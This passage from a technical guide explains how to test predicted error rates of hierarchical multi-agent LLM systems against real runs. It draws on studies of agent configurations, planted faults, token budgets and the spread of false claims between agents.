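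*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, a vote of 64 samples did worse than a single sample on most problems in a hard science benchmark. Voting can still raise average accuracy in such a case. It lowers accuracy by at most ten points on a problem that the model gets right 10% of the time, but can raise it by forty on one that the model gets right 60% of the time. However, two signals computed from a few samples couldn't identify the problems on which voting would help. A team therefore needs labelled items to decide whether to use voting, and should compare the vote with a single run on each type of work.

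## Comparing the prediction with a running system

The prediction for the whole tree can be wrong even when every worker, lead and checker has been measured carefully, because the formulas also contain assumptions about how the parts combine. To check those assumptions, a team has to run the tree on tasks with known answers.

### Setting up the comparison

A team should write down its prediction before it runs the tree, because afterwards it can nearly always find an error rate that fits the results. The prediction should cover every level, since the lower levels provide more data and help show where a mismatch starts. For 30 tables in the running example, the model predicts about 30 wrong reports among the workers' 600, 29 among the leads' 120, and 20 wrong tables. The finished tables are weak evidence on their own, because a tree with a true success rate of 33% could easily get anywhere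 from 5 to 15 of the 30 right.

Changing the shape of the tree tests the assumptions about depth and fan-out, but only if the model predicts a large difference. Doubling the table to forty countries, with ten workers per lead, lowers the predicted success rate from 33% to 12%. About 60 runs of each design would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Removing the leads raises the predicted rate only to 35%, and detecting that difference would take more than 4,000 runs of each design.

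The comparison should include a single agent with the same tasks and tools, because a tree of agents can perform exactly as predicted and still do worse than one agent. The budgets should also be equal, but the team running the comparison has to decide which budget matters, such as time or tokens. *RoboTeam* (2026) compared a single agent with three multi-agent systems at controlling groups of robot arms, all using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each of the four eventually completed 27 to 29 tasks, but within six hours per task, the multi-agent systems completed 22 or 23 and the single agent completed 14. The hierarchical system was one of the fastest, but it used 1.9 times as many tokens as a system that added agents only when they could share the work.

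A token budget can be defined in several ways. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so counting both kinds would mostly have penalized a team for giving the same instructions to several agents. Yang and Shi therefore counted only generated tokens, including hidden reasoning, and had each team's agents share one budget. Matching budgets often removes a team's advantage. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites an audit in which repeated sampling from one model did at least as well as a debate between agents in 93% of comparisons with matched context budgets.

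### A study of 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared five ways of organizing agents while keeping the tasks, tools and prompts the same. The revised version covers 260 configurations, with up to nine models on each of six benchmarks. One design was a single agent, and another had a central orchestrator directing three other agents. In the "independent" design, three agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them.

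The central orchestrator raised the average success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1% (a relative gain of 80.8%). It lowered the rate on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft, from 56.8% to 28.2% (a relative loss of 50.3%). The financial questions divided naturally into news, company filings and operations. A typical planning task needed only three short steps in sequence, and the orchestrator wasted effort by sending one agent to research a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

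Averaged over the six benchmarks, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and the central orchestrator 46.3%. The average therefore hides both effects.

The token budgets in this study may have been less equal than they seem. Kim and colleagues report about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every design, but also that the single agent had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the central orchestrator, although their success rates were nearly the same. Both figures can be correct if the second includes tokens not used for reasoning. The orchestrator's team would then have used about three times as many tokens in total as the single agent.

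Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and the design. It correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but did less well on three newer models tested on a web-browsing benchmark. It predicted a 52% success rate for each model working alone, but the actual rates were 45%, 36% and 34%. It was more accurate for the central orchestrator, where it predicted 48% and the actual rates were 48%, 44% and 48%. It ranked a hybrid of orchestration and peer discussion first for all three models, but the hybrid was never the best design.

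The study's best-known advice is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Chance can produce part of this pattern. Bad luck in a test lowers the single agent's score and makes the team's advantage look larger, so the advantage tends to shrink as the score rises even when the two are unrelated. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's ability and the team's advantage on different tasks. In their simulations, the simpler method found a nonexistent decline 20% of the time, compared with 7% for theirs.

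A test of the rule on customer-service tasks with a simulated customer compared a single agent with a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser. The team did worse in 12 of 13 combinations of model and industry and tied in the other. In the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. When a different model played the customer, the tie became a ten-point gain for the team, so a fair test must also keep the simulated customer fixed.

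These results are a good reason to distrust the 45% rule for customer service, but weak evidence against hierarchies in general. The orchestrator had to plan without seeing the definitions of the database agent's tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change the database ran exactly as written. The results also depend on the model used. Kim and colleagues' main results come from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the models in Yang and Shi's study were small. With the much newer model in *RoboTeam*, the designs hardly differed in how many tasks they eventually completed. None of these percentages should go directly into a forecast for current agents.

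### The 17-fold error amplification

A widely quoted figure from the study is easy to misuse in a model of compounding. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google blog post about an earlier version of the study, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that independent agents "amplified errors by 17.2x", compared with 4.4 times under a central orchestrator. They described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

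The 17.2 figure can't be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time in the revised study, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. With a central orchestrator, the ratio was about 1.01.

The revised paper distinguishes task-level amplification, which is the ratio of failure rates, from trace-level amplification. It puts the task-level figure at about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 is a trace-level figure, an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. Kim and colleagues used one trace-level value per design for all six benchmarks. By itself, this value did not significantly predict success once their formula included the other measures (p = 0.66). The study gives no basis for multiplying a worker's 5% error rate by 17.2 to get 86%.

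### Planting an error and following it

To learn what happens to an error after it occurs, which success rates don't show, researchers can plant a known error and record which later results it affects.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how planted faults spread in 750 runs of arithmetic chains with three to seven stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out every stage, and each stage used the result of the one before. When the fault was a broken tool, the model did the calculation without it and all the later stages were right. An ambiguous instruction corrupted an average of 3.7 of the five later stages in the longest chains. The other three faults were a corrupted value in the context, conflicting outputs and an action taken too early, and each corrupted every later stage regardless of the chain's length.

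In a related experiment, retries did not repair these three faults, because each new attempt started from the same bad input. In the retry formula, ε_r is then one, so even a checker that caught every error would leave the error rate unchanged. With access to a trusted copy of the earlier value, the model repaired 67% of faults other than broken tools, up from 8%.

Part of the result follows from the design, since a stage that must use a wrong number will usually produce another wrong number. One agent also played every role, so the experiment doesn't test real handoffs. Still, the experiment suggests that a team should estimate visible and silent errors separately. If two-fifths of the workers' errors in the running example were visible failures, and the leads repaired all of them, the effective error rate would fall from 5% to 3% and the chance of a correct table would rise from 33% to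 50%. The repair rate needs to be measured on the actual work, because it can change with the task. When Chen and colleagues presented the same arithmetic as a loan application, recovery from broken tools fell from 100% to 70%.

Errors can also decrease as work passes along a chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three models in turn answered a question about one of ten topics, such as black holes or the Roman Empire. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later models may have removed or weakened correct claims along with false ones, but the drop in accuracy is small and the study covered only ten topics.

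These average scores show that a handoff need not make errors worse, although they aren't failure probabilities. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, so it could correct mistakes in them. A root that receives only a lead's summary has much less information for doing so.

Evidence on whether hierarchies limit the damage from errors seems to conflict. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) describes an early experiment in which deliberately putting mistakes into agents' responses reduced performance by 5.5% in hierarchies and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. In the later experiments with lost and corrupted messages, hierarchical teams almost always failed and flat teams often succeeded. The results probably differ because the two agents below the top one in the 2024 hierarchies talked to each other, so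 one could object to the other's mistake. Workers in a tree like the running example can't do this because they don't see one another's reports.

### When false claims circulate

If agents exchange messages repeatedly, a false claim can spread somewhat like an infection. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this with two probabilities. β is the chance that a message containing the claim leads its reader to adopt it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. (This δ is unrelated to the crowding exponent in the retention law.) If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

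s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π(1 − β · s_j(t))],

where the product Π covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but adopts it from at least one message.

While few agents hold the claim, its prevalence grows by a factor of about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) per round. It therefore spreads if

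βρ(A) > δ.

Here A is a matrix that records which agents read which others' messages, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It is unrelated to the error correlation ρ. Suppose that both briefs and reports in the running example can carry the claim in every round. For a tree with four leads and five workers each, ρ(A) is √(4 + 5) = 3. If the root directed all twenty workers itself, ρ(A) would be √20 ≈ 4.5, and if all 25 agents read one another's messages, it would be 24. With δ at 10%, the claim would spread if β were above 3.3% in the tree, 2.2% in the flat design and 0.4% in the fully connected one.

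The condition is less useful for a tree in which each agent reports once. If messages travel in only one direction, ρ(A) is zero and the condition can't hold, but a false claim can still reach the root. At β = 0.92, the value Xie and colleagues fitted for layered systems, a worker's false claim would survive two reports 85% of the time. In all four network types they fitted, δ was at most 0.025 in the main version of the model. With δ that low, almost any network where messages circulate meets the condition, so the condition does little to distinguish safe designs from dangerous ones.

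Researchers planted an error in six popular agent frameworks by putting an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, including some with a reviewer, every agent ended up relying on the notice. Models are trained to follow instructions, so an ordinary mistake in a report would probably spread less.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error planted in that agent reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An error that reaches few agents can still make the output wrong. If a worker in the running example gets a country wrong and its lead and the root both accept the report, the table is wrong even though only three of the 25 agents (12%) hold the error.

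### A fitting curve without a proven cause

Even when a compounding model matches the data, something else may have caused the failures. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) compared ways for language models to use an analysis tool to answer questions about a program's code. With Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open model, an agent that chose its own steps answered 25% of the questions correctly. When the model only had to fill in a structured form, which ordinary software turned into a query, it answered 58% correctly.

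The agent took 4.8 steps on average. Narasimhan calculates that an accuracy of 90% per step would give about 59% over a whole run, and considers this consistent with the gap between the methods. But the study did not measure per-step accuracy, and a freely chosen value can match any result. For example, 75% per step would reproduce the agent's 25% almost exactly. Narasimhan acknowledges this, calling the compounding explanation "structural rather than experimentally isolated".

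Some runs also appear to have failed for other reasons. In 8 of 60, the agent reached its limit of ten steps without giving an answer. In others, it found the right result but misreported it. Two smaller models took only about three steps each and did worse, at 15%, so the number of steps can't explain the differences between models. A better test would vary the number of steps while keeping the work the same, or restart the agent halfway with a correct intermediate result, as Zhao did with arithmetic.

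### Finding the assumption that failed

Suppose the running example produces 45 correct tables out of 100 instead of the predicted 33. The 95% interval is 36% to 55%, so the difference from 33% is unlikely to be chance. The leads may be repairing about 30% of the wrong country reports, or the workers on a task may share mistakes, with an error correlation of about 0.23 under the common-shock model. Either would give 45%. Checking the workers' reports would help distinguish the two, because all twenty should be right in about 36 tasks out of 100 if the leads repair errors, and in about 49 if the workers share mistakes.

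The table lists common mismatches, the assumptions they cast doubt on, and what to examine next.

| Result of the test | Assumption in doubt | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks succeed than the product rule predicts | Every error is fatal, errors are independent, or tasks are equally hard | Wrong worker reports in successful tasks; easy and hard tasks separately |
| Fewer tasks succeed, though workers err as often as expected | Correct parts combine into a correct whole | Mistakes in dividing and merging work; software failures |
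| Workers err more often in the tree than in their own tests | The test subtasks resemble the real ones | The same subtasks with carefully written briefs |
| Success falls faster than predicted as fan-out grows | A lead's error rate doesn't depend on how many reports it reads | Merging errors with 5, 10 and 20 correct reports |
| Success falls faster than predicted as depth grows | Briefs and reports preserve everything needed | The level at which needed findings disappear |
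| Voting helps less than predicted | Copies of a worker err independently | Items that most copies get wrong |
| Checks help less than predicted | Recall is as high on real errors as in tests, or retries err independently | Samples of passed reports and of retries |
| The tree beats a single agent only when it uses more tokens | The structure itself produces the gain | A single agent, or a vote of several runs, with the same number of tokens |

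Because the team chose the revision to fit the old tasks, it should test the revised model on new ones. The choice of explanation also changes the prediction for a larger table. With forty countries, the predicted success rate would rise from 12% to 22% if the leads repair errors, or to 29% if the workers share mistakes.
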